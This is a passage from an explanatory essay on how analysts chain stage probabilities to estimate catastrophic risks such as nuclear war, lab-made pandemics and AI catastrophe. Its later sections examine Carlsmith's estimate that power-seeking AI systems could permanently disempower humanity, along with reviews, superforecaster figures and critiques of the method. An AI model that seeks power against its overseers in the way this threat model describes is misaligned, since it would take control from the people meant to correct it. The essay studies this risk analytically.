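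Drouin and colleagues also warn that analysts may discard important combinations of failures if they ignore the correlation when calculating how often each combination occurs. A reactor model contains so many combinations that analysts usually discard those whose calculated frequency falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a billion, they would discard the joint failure of the control rods under the independent model but keep it under the 1% common-cause model. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe can make the same mistake by dismissing a route because its probability is negligible when its stages are treated as independent.

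Dependence is hard to estimate even for equipment that engineers can test. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) gave analysts a standard framework, but later research for the NRC on earthquakes reported no consensus on how to improve the treatment of components shaken by the same earthquake. Analysts can assume that identical pumps in the same room fail independently, partly together or always together, and the choice can change the findings. Analysts of nuclear war and pandemics have much less evidence, so they should expect to try several degrees of dependence between stages and report all the results, rather than measure the correct one.

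### What Bayesian networks add

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, with arrows leading to it from its parents, the quantities that directly affect it. A table gives each node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. According to Beard and colleagues, any fault tree can be rewritten as a Bayesian network, and networks handle dependence and common-cause failures much better. In 2020, they knew of no one who had used a network to study existential risk directly, although others had applied them to disasters such as catastrophic floods in China.

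The earlier example of mild and severe crises can be drawn as a small network with three nodes: severity, nuclear use and escalation. Arrows run from severity to both of the others, and from nuclear use to escalation. The network needs five probabilities: one for how often crises are severe, two for nuclear use and two for escalation. Hellman's chain needs only two after the crisis has begun.

In return, analysts can use the network to update their estimates from what happens in a crisis. If someone uses a nuclear weapon, the probability that the crisis is severe rises from 10% to 53%, and the probability of escalation rises with it. If the crisis ends without nuclear use, the probability that it was severe falls to 5.5%. Beard and colleagues list this ability to use near misses as an advantage of networks.

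An analyst must estimate 2ᵏ probabilities for a stage that depends on k yes-or-no events, so a chain of six stages in which each depends on all the earlier ones requires 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. Only six of these are multiplied together to give the probability of the catastrophe. The other 57 cover cases where an earlier stage does not occur, and the analyst needs them only if the catastrophe can still happen by another route. Estimating a full network is therefore a poor use of effort for a single route, but adding one node for a common cause may be worth the few extra estimates.

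Someone still has to supply those numbers. Beard and colleagues rate networks above fault trees for rigour and for handling uncertainty but below them for accessibility, and warn that the modeller's prior probabilities can dominate the result when evidence is sparse. There has been only one Cuban missile crisis, so the modeller has to judge how many crises in ten are severe without being able to count them. A network can't improve that judgement, but it helps in a dispute by showing where the judgement enters and what depends on it.

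An ordinary network also treats the probabilities in its tables as known. If several values depend on the same unknown, the analyst has to add a node for it. Suppose leaders in a crisis are equally likely to be restrained or reckless, and Hellman's last two values are both 10% if they are restrained and both 50% if they are reckless. Each value averages 30%, and multiplying the averages gives a 9% chance of full-scale war per crisis. A network with a node for the leaders' behavior multiplies the values within each case, which gives 1% and 25%, and then averages the results to get 13%.

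It also shows why. A first nuclear use would be strong evidence that the leaders are reckless, raising the probability that they are from 50% to 83%, so the right conditional probability of escalation is 43%, not 30%. Multiplying the 30% chance of first use by 43% gives 13%. An expert who considers what a first use would reveal about the leaders will give something like 43% without any network, and the product of the stages will then have the right mean. Getting the range right still requires the link, because the chance of war per crisis is 1% if leaders are restrained and 25% if they are reckless.

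## Checking the total for missing routes and against the record

An analyst can link every stage of a chain correctly and still get a total that is far too low, because the chain covers only one route. It also helps to look for routes that the estimate leaves out and to ask how likely the actual past would have been if the total were right.

### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Baum and colleagues tried to list every way one state could come to attack another with nuclear weapons. They found 14 and arranged them on two branches.

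On the first branch, a state knows it isn't under nuclear attack and strikes first anyway. This can start from a war the state itself is fighting, a proxy war, or a crisis without a war. Each of these can escalate intentionally or unintentionally, which makes six routes.

On the second branch, a state strikes because it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. In four routes, a real explosion misleads it: someone sets off a state's weapon without authority, terrorists set off a bomb they built, or a weapon explodes by accident at home or abroad. In the other four, the state reacts to a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a nonmilitary event such as a moonrise, human error or a technical fault.

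Hellman's 2008 chain covers part of the two crisis routes, and only for Cuba. The 2013 simulation covers false alarms and terrorism, but only as routes to war between the United States and Russia. Neither includes a war between India and Pakistan, which fought each other in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a narrower and more detailed set of routes. Barrett drew three fault trees for it, all for unintended war between the United States and Russia. The first covers false alarms and resembles the tree in the 2013 simulation. The second begins with a conventional conflict near Russia that draws in American forces. An American action then crosses a line that Russia treats as grounds for using smaller nuclear weapons, and a strategic launch follows. For example, NATO aircraft might bomb command posts, following standard doctrine,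 and Russian leaders might conclude that NATO was trying to disable their nuclear forces.

The third tree concerns Dead Hand, a Russian launch system. If sensors detected a nuclear explosion and communications failed, it would let an officer in a Russian bunker launch missiles without orders from national leaders. Western analysts disagree about how fully Russia deployed it. Barrett gave no probabilities for any of the trees. Adding them would still give no estimate for a deliberate first strike or a war between other countries.

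An analyst can leave out some missing routes because they are too unlikely to matter. For example, a meteor exploding near Moscow could give Dead Hand a false sign of attack. According to Barrett, about one asteroid a year explodes somewhere in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT. The area within 100 km of Moscow is about 0.006% of the Earth's surface, so such an explosion should happen there about once in 16,000 years. If Russia turns the system on only in crises, and crises take up 0.16% of the time as in the 2013 simulation, an explosion should coincide with a crisis about once in 10 million years. It is safe to treat the two as independent, since political crises don't affect when meteors arrive. The route is even less likely to end in a launch, because communications would also have to fail at the same moment and the officer would have to decide to launch.

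An easy way to find missing routes that matter is to compare lists drawn up by different people. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which Congress required, names seven classes of nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorized and misinformed. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. If it does so in a calm period, the war has no obvious place among the 14 routes, because all six routes to a deliberate first strike start from a war or a crisis. The study warns that its own list is also incomplete, and that leaving out a class makes the estimated risk too low.

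### Why the model has no probabilities

Baum and colleagues thought that assigning probabilities in their model would take a lot of guesswork and that the results would probably be quite wrong. As a first step, they compiled 60 historical incidents and sorted them by route. The incidents give some idea of how often each route begins, but not how likely it is to end in war.

To estimate that, someone has to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree. Baum and colleagues cite one study arguing that many incidents came quite close and another arguing that none has since 1945. One incident may not have happened at all. A former missile operator said that in October 1962 his crew on Okinawa received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles, questioned it and saw it withdrawn, but others dispute his account.

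Baum and colleagues also expect that they found a larger share of the conventional wars than of the incidents involving nuclear terrorism, and a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents. They found no incidents for two routes: a proxy war that escalates against the leaders' wishes, and an accidental explosion on foreign soil. An analyst who entered zero for these routes would remove them from the model.

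### What adding routes does to the total

The total for the two branches is

rate of threats × P(first strike given a threat) + rate of false beliefs × P(launch given a false belief).

The full model has 14 such terms. If each route begins once in ten years and then has to pass three stages, each with a probability of 10%, its rate is 0.01% a year, and the 14 together have a rate of 0.14% a year. Adding a route can't lower the total, and adding a condition to a route can't raise it, so an analyst who puts all the effort into adding conditions to one route will tend to underestimate the total.

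The routes must not overlap, or the same war counts twice. Checking for overlap can also expose a contradiction. A false alarm during a Cuban-type crisis is one way such a crisis can end in nuclear war, so the rate of war by that route should be no higher than the top of Hellman's range, 0.5% a year. In the 2013 simulation, which took its crisis rate from Hellman, false alarms during crises contribute about 1% a year to the mean. Anyone adding the two estimates must first decide which to change.

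Adding routes also affects the width of the range. For example, each of the 14 routes could have a rate between 0.001% and 0.1% a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Errors in the 14 rates | 90% interval for the total, per year | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 0.16% to 0.46% | 3 |
| All in step | 0.018% to 1.1% | 63 |

The mean is 0.3% in both rows, but the second row is closer to the truth because the routes share some influences. Baum and colleagues name three: political tension, the norm against using nuclear weapons, and the reliability of the weapons and warning systems. Barrett likewise found that tension underlies all three RAND trees. An analyst who is too optimistic about future tension will therefore be too optimistic about every route at once. Treating the errors as independent would let them largely cancel, making the total look much better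 known than any single route.

Adding missing routes can widen the range as well as raise it. The National Academies point out that analysts who discover a new way for a system to fail may end up more uncertain than before. In that case, their earlier range was too narrow.

### What years without a war can rule out

If the probability of nuclear war is p a year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections rejects any p for which that chance is below 5%. The 2013 simulation used 37 years of experience with the present warning systems, and for 37 years the limit is

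1 − 0.05^(1/37) = 7.8%,

or about 8% a year. Over the 66 years from 1955 to 2021, which Hellman counts as the era of nuclear deterrence, the limit is 4.4%.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 37 years without a war | Chance of 66 years without a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 94% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% |
| 3% | 32% | 13% |
| 7% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

The test rejects very little because decades are short compared with the average wait for a war at these levels of risk. At 1% a year, the average wait is a century, and 66 years without a war are about as likely as not. They are less than twice as likely at 0.1% a year. Rejecting 1% would take about 300 years without a war, and rejecting 0.1% about 3,000. No period without a war, however long, can set a lower limit on the risk, because a risk of zero would also fit the record.

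The test is more useful for a total than for a single route. Each of 14 routes could have a rate of 4% a year and pass the test on its own, but together they would produce a war about every two years. The test also needs evidence that wasn't used to make the estimate. Barrett and colleagues had already used the 37 years to estimate how rarely officers report a false alarm to a leader, so the same years can't fully confirm their result.

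Some published estimates fail the check against the record. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) lists a 2007 estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin of a 20% chance per year of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city. No such attack has happened in the 19 years since, and at 20% a year the chance of that was 1.4%. Two other experts on the list gave even odds of nuclear terrorism within a decade. At that rate, the chance of 22 years without an attack was 22%, so the record isn't enough to reject their figure. In a 2005 survey by the office of Senator Richard Lugar, 79 respondents gave chances from 0 to 100% for a nuclear attack within ten years. The ten years passed without one, which refuted only the answers of 100%.

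Baum and colleagues also consider counting the Second World War as a nuclear war, since it ended in nuclear attacks. That gives one nuclear war in 72 years, or 1.4% a year. They reject this as an estimate of today's risk, mainly because only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation.

### Hellman's estimate from the whole record

By 2020, Hellman was starting his estimate from the record. In comments to the committee that wrote the National Academies study, he argued that 10% a year was almost surely too high, because it would leave less than one chance in 500 of surviving 60 years without a nuclear war. He thought 0.1% a year was too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That left 1% a year, to the nearest power of ten, which he took to cover about 0.3% to 3%.

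The upper limit rests on the record, and the arithmetic is right. At a 10% risk per year, the chance of 60 years without nuclear war is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 1 in 556. The lower limit can't come from the record. In a later chapter, Hellman based it on a short chain of two estimates, a crisis rate and a probability of war given a crisis. He reasoned that one major crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in 1,000 years, and that at least one of the 15 would probably end in nuclear war. That is more likely than not only if each crisis has more than a 4.5% chance of leading to war. At 10% per crisis, the chance of at least one war is 79%, but at Bundy's 1% it is 14%. The lower limit therefore depends on the same single crisis and the same disputed judgement as the 2008 estimate.

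The range of 0.3% to 3% is also narrower than the argument supports. Rejecting 0.1% and 10% leaves every value between them possible. A risk of 4% a year has a 9% chance of producing 60 years without a war, so the record doesn't exclude it, and the argument gives no reason to exclude 0.2% but include 0.3%. Hellman informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and the vast majority agreed that 10% seemed too high and 0.1% too low. Their agreement shows that the limits are intuitive, but it isn't independent evidence for them, because the people he polled were relying on the same record as he was.

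Hellman still had good reasons to prefer this method for a first estimate. James Scouras, a nuclear analyst at Johns Hopkins University, had told him that a full chain would need great care to keep biases from affecting the conclusion. The record also covers all routes together, so nobody has to list them. And Hellman's first question was whether the risk is acceptable, which doesn't require much precision. He would accept a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, roughly that of an extinction-level asteroid impact, but even 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century. He would therefore still find the risk unacceptable if the true figure were somewhat below his range.

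He continued to recommend chains for finding ways to reduce the risk. A government can't use a total taken from the record to decide whether to move its submarines or change its launch procedures.

### A pandemic that may belong in the record

The record is an even weaker test of the laboratory estimates, because a decade without a laboratory-made pandemic is likely under any of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures or Fouchier's.

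But the record may contain a case. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. H1N1 viruses had stopped circulating among people in 1957, and the new virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, so this one had probably spent the intervening years in a freezer. How it returned to circulation is still unsettled. Some researchers suspect a laboratory accident, but Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall argued in 2015 that a trial of a poorly weakened live vaccine was more likely.

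If the 1977 outbreak counts as a pandemic caused by research, there has been one in the 76 years since 1950, or 1.3% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 7%. If it doesn't count, there have been none that researchers agree on, and the upper limit is about 4% a year. Counting it raises the central estimate from zero to 1.3%, but the two ranges overlap so much that neither can be used to choose between the published chains. Gryphon Scientific's range for American laboratories, multiplied by four to cover the world, gives a 6% to 33% chance of at least one such pandemic in 76 years, so one case would be mildly surprising at the low end but not at the high end.

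The dispute matters more for whether the estimate includes every route. If Rozo and Gronvall are right that the outbreak came from a vaccine trial, it would be evidence of a route that Lipsitch and Inglesby's chain leaves out. The outbreak would still count towards the total risk from research, but it would not be evidence about the chain's first stage, which covers laboratory-acquired infections.

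### Records that only survivors can read

Baum and colleagues warn that all such tests are subject to an observation selection effect, because only survivors can examine the record. If every nuclear war killed everyone, all observers would find a record without one, however high the risk had been. Baum and colleagues therefore conclude that the risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

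The size of the effect depends on how many people would remain after a war. If a nuclear war reduced the number of later observers to a tenth, then among people looking back after 66 years, those who see no war would be overrepresented by a factor of ten. Correcting for this raises the 95% limit from 4.4% to 7.6% a year. A risk of 10% a year is still ruled out, because only about 1% of observers would see 66 years without a war. If a war left only one in a hundred observers, that share would rise to 9%, and a risk of 10% a year would no longer be ruled out.

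According to Scouras (2019), no credible nuclear war would kill everyone. If so, the effect weakens Hellman's upper limit without removing it. The effect matters far more for the extinction stage in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's chain, because no one can ever find a human extinction in the record.

Some philosophers reject the correction. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can't observe having been shot dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the squad meant to miss. On this view, survival is evidence of a low risk even when nobody could have observed the alternative. Most of the dispute doesn't apply to smaller events, because people survive them and can count them.

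### When the model itself is wrong

A missing route is one way for a model to be wrong, and there are others, including a false theory and a slip in the arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave the general formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe given sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(catastrophe given unsound).

A chained estimate supplies only the second of these four numbers. Take the lowest version of Hellman's chain, which uses Bundy's figure and gives 0.002% a year. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is

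0.95 × 0.002% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.052%,

If the chain gives 0.002% and the fallback is 1%, the total is 26 times the chain's figure. If the numbers are reversed, the total is 0.95%, almost the same as the chain's 1%. Likewise, Lipsitch and Inglesby's doubt about Fouchier's very low figure would have mattered little if his figure had been high.

The formula needs a figure for the case in which the argument fails. A rough estimate from the record is most useful here because it doesn't depend on the chain's list of routes or on most of its stage values. For nuclear war, the analyst can try several fallback values below the 4.4% limit and report how the total changes.

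### What the large studies concluded

The National Academies committee was not asked to estimate the risk of nuclear war and did not do so. It concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability, that the routes to nuclear war are numerous and interdependent, and that different methods suit different questions. It said Hellman's order-of-magnitude method "merits further investigation" but nobody had tested it widely. Given the uncertainties, the committee also thought it unclear how relevant an overall estimate would be to policy.

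The National Academies expected relative risks to be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones, and easier to communicate. But its committee noted that analysts generally have to start from an absolute risk to calculate a relative one, so they still need a total.

A Johns Hopkins University study compared four approaches: historical cases, expert judgement, chains and fault trees, and complex systems theory. In the resulting book, *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras concluded that no single approach is sufficient and that analysts should combine what each contributes. The book includes Hellman's chapter, with its estimate of 1% a year. Another chapter, on historical cases, identifies 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized explosions. According to the chapter, such work should show which routes deserve attention but is unlikely to produce clear point estimates.

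The committee's second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), examined how the US government analyses these risks in practice. The committee found many analyses of narrow questions but few of the overall risk. Officials commonly relied on leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence, or planned for the worst or the most likely scenario. The committee wanted them to consider more routes and the dependencies between them, to improve their chances of anticipating rare but catastrophic events. The National Academies wrote that a reliable analysis needs a realistic and "in principle complete" description of the ways the outcome could happen. By that standard, none of the published chains for nuclear war gives a reliable total. The model with 14 routes comes closest to being complete, but it contains no numbers.

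## How AI risk decompositions set their stages and ranges

The best-known estimate of catastrophe from AI gives a number for every stage but follows only one route, unlike the model with 14 routes to nuclear war. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 5% chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can no longer control, with disastrous results. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His stages concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with more power.

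### Carlsmith's six stages

| Stage, by 2070 | Probability, given the stages above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
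| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first stage's probability on Open Philanthropy's studies of AI progress and on expert opinion, and the rest on his own judgement. None of the values comes from a count. He gave the third stage only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and regulation and liability to make developers cautious. He kept the fourth at 65% because he expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. The fifth is low because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humans losing control. He said he hadn't thought very much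 about the sixth.

The third stage describes the difficulty of an engineering problem, and the sixth is largely a moral judgement, so neither is an event that someone could look for in a record. Some stages aren't strictly necessary. For example, someone might deploy a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second stage. Carlsmith therefore called his total a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, and considered adding a percentage point or two. Like Hellman's lower bound, it holds only if the stage values aren't too high. The total also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI system that does what they want.

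Carlsmith got his range by multiplying low values for all the stages together, then high values, which gave totals from 1% or less to about 40%. He didn't publish those values, but they needn't have been extreme, since six stages at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. He also drew the stages from distributions, which narrowed the range a bit, but he noted that this missed some of the correlations. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new values for the stages.

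Carlsmith states each premise conditional on all the earlier ones, so the chain formally passes the first check for dependence. He doubted that this was enough, because people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened and to revise their other beliefs to match. They may also be reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, in which case every added stage lowers the final estimate.

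To partly check whether extra stages were lowering his total, he rewrote the argument with three stages instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the extra stages had been lowering the total, the three-stage version should have produced a higher figure, but its figure was slightly lower. The test is weak because he had tried to make the versions agree and was used to thinking in six stages. He also wrote versions that estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but their stage values are just the original ones subtracted from 100%.

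### What other people entered

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers for their own probabilities for each stage, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the answers of twelve. Their totals range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), with a median of about 2.8%. Nearly all of the difference between Thorstad's total and Carlsmith's comes from the third and fifth stages, to which Thorstad gave 0.1% and 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would be 0.7%.

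Nine of the twelve gave a number for every stage. Multiplying the nine's median for each stage gives 9.6%, but multiplying each one's own numbers and then taking the median gives 3.5%. The nuclear survey had the same problem with medians.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same stages. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares their medians from May 2023 with his own estimates.

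| Stage | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the values above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying this group's medians gives about a fifth of its own overall estimate, whereas multiplying the nine reviewers' medians gave almost three times theirs.

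The wording of a stage also affects the estimate. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems and a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ, so the answers are compatible, though he wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap. Someone who treated the terms as interchangeable could halve the overall risk estimate by using AGI instead of APS systems.

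### Drawing the stages at random

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates tried to use simulation to put an interval on the result of Carlsmith's chain. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The questions took the invention of AGI as given and separated AI that escapes control from AI that someone deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%.

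The computer then picked one person's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates's best single figure was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7%.

Bates explains the drop by noting that high and low draws don't cancel in a product. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a final draw of 100% can't raise that. This explains why so many of the products are small, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe, because the mean of a product of independent draws is the product of the stage means. That mean is 9.65%, according to a commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay.

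The other two figures use a different average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back to a probability. The result tends to be further from 50% than an ordinary mean. Most of the stage answers were above 50%, so this method raised the stage averages, and their product was 18.7%. Most of the simulated products were far below 50%, so it lowered their average to 1.6%.

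The commenter used a bet to show why the ordinary mean is the right one for decisions. Suppose you think your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The ordinary mean is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone who used that figure would turn the bet down.

Another commenter used Bates's own results to make the point. One version of the essay gave a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

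Bates replied that no single average is a good summary and that the shape of the distribution matters more. If a bad electrician wired some of the houses in a street, each house is either quite safe or very dangerous, and it makes more sense for a buyer to find out which than to rely on the street's average fire risk. That is a good argument for research when the spread reflects a fact that someone could discover. But in this survey the spread reflects disagreement between 42 people, who may have different opinions about the same moderately dangerous world.

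Bates admits that the simulation method is also "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It combines one person's view of the third stage with someone else's view of the fifth, although people who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about others. For Carlsmith's nine reviewers, mixing the answers at random gives a mean of 5.6%, while keeping each person's six answers together gives 11.2%.

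Several readers also objected that Bates had taken the structure of the chain for granted. Bates had looked for other models with explicit probabilities and found only Carlsmith's and its reviews. The same kind of survey would probably have given a much higher result if it had used a model in which any one of several failures could lead to catastrophe.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several of these objections rest on an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. It starts with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. Silver gave him a 2% chance, which is about what six 50% chances multiply to (1.6%).

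*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the main mistake was failing to use conditional probabilities. Silver had probably judged the later stages by what he believed about Trump in 2015. He should have asked what he would believe about Trump and the voters if Trump had won the earlier stages.

Another mistake is to avoid high probabilities for individual stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A forecaster who thinks such numbers sound overconfident will give lower ones, as the cautious expert did in turning 90% into 60% over ten stages. With enough stages, this can make anything look unlikely.

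The last mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it, as Carlsmith acknowledged of his own premises.

The chain rule still holds, but people disagree about whether forecasters can supply properly conditional values, and the evidence on that is thin. Silver's forecast is a single case, and Yudkowsky discussed it because it looked wrong. Respondents to Bates's survey also estimated the whole probability directly, and their average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the stages. The figures for self-described experts were 39.1% and 29.6%. Lowering each of six stage values by 4% or 5% could produce gaps like these, but multiplying averages can also produce a gap without any such bias. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated 65% overall, although his stages multiply to 44%.

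These direct estimates are higher than the products, as we would expect from the argument. Nobody knows which are closer to the truth, because nobody can yet score a forecast of this catastrophe. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether their product differed from the figure they would have given directly, but even a clear yes would show only that the two methods disagree.

Soares and Eli Lifland, another reviewer, objected to which outcome Carlsmith split into stages. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. He thought survival was the outcome that requires many things to go right. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, likewise thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely,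 instead of how it avoids catastrophe.

A cautious forecaster's habits would then bias the result in the opposite direction. If survival requires four achievements and the forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 41% and the chance of catastrophe is 59%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error in lists of alternative routes. If ten independent routes to an outcome each have a true probability of 1% and the analyst gives each 5%, the total comes out at 40% instead of just under 10%.

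Carlsmith's main defence of his method is that it helps people to disagree productively, and the reviews partly support this. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both put the overall risk at 2%, so asking only for the total would have hidden their disagreement about almost every stage. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems arrive by 2070 and a 95% chance that, given the stages in between, they then cause a trillion dollars of damage. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two stages.

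But finding a disagreement doesn't settle it. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and moved only somewhat towards their numbers, partly because he didn't find their written arguments persuasive. He compared this with FRI's 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters still disagreed after discussing the risks. A tournament participant replied that people had hardly argued, at least in their own group.

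### Fault trees and models of misuse

Tony Barrett and Seth Baum applied their nuclear method to AI in 2017, building a fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans in all respects. They concentrated on AI that reaches this level by repeatedly improving itself. The tree combines events in the AI's development with failures of the people who manage it, and a linked influence diagram adds actions that could lower the risk. Barrett and Baum took the structure from published work and offered it as a basis for later calculation. One cause can feed several branches of such a tree, so the tree shows where branches depend on one another, but without probabilities it can't show how much that dependence matters.

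Newer models of AI misuse do include numbers. Like FRI's epidemic forecasts, they usually compare the risk with and without help from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the nonprofit SaferAI, first estimates the risk from each kind of cyberattack without AI. Human experts and language models then estimate how much AI changes each factor in that risk, given the AI's scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. The model combines the factors in a Bayesian network and samples from it.

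This handles one kind of dependence between events well. A more capable AI scores higher on the tests, which can raise several factors at once, such as the number of attacks and their chance of success. The main result is a relative increase in expected harm, so an error in the baseline largely cancels out, as it did in Gryphon's comparisons of laboratories.

Shared uncertainty is harder to deal with. If the tests exaggerate how useful AI is to real attackers, all the factor estimates will be too high. Suppose AI multiplies each of three factors by something between 1 and 4, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With independent draws, the 90% interval for the total increase runs from 2.5 to 25 times. If the three multipliers are always equal, it runs from 1.2 to 52 times. To get the wider interval, the analyst has to link the estimates, for example through a node for the tests' reliability.

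### When the first stage is nearly settled

In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that APS systems would exist by 2070, but by November 2026 there was little reason left to doubt it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this estimate as their most important evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That range seems to be the spread between their individual forecasts rather than any one forecaster's interval.

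Both milestones are more demanding than the capability Carlsmith's first stage requires, which is to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also covers many sceptics of the new forecasts. But a sceptic can reject forecasts of 2027, or even 2035, and still think the first stage almost certain by 2070. The main way that stage could fail now is a lasting halt to AI development.

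Raising Carlsmith's 65% to 100% lifts his total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Learning that a stage with probability p is certain to happen multiplies the total by 1/p, so the total rises by the largest factor for people who thought the stage unlikely.

| Whose values | First stage | Product of the stages | Product if the first stage is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
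| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 80% | 0.21% | 0.26% |

(Wallace gave no value for the sixth stage, so the table uses 100%.) Wallace and the engineer no longer agree. Anyone who had recorded only their 2% totals could not have updated them, which is the best argument for publishing the stages along with the total.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising the first stage alone to 100% would have brought it only to 7.9%, so the revision must have involved the later stages or other routes.

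The table keeps the later values fixed, which is right only if the date of arrival makes no difference to them. Carlsmith's values cover any arrival before 2070, so they average over early and late ones. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave a 15% chance to arrival before 2030, followed by catastrophe 20% of the time, and a 50% chance to arrival between 2030 and 2070, followed by catastrophe 4.3% of the time. The total is

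0.15 × 20% + 0.50 × 4.3% = 5.2%,

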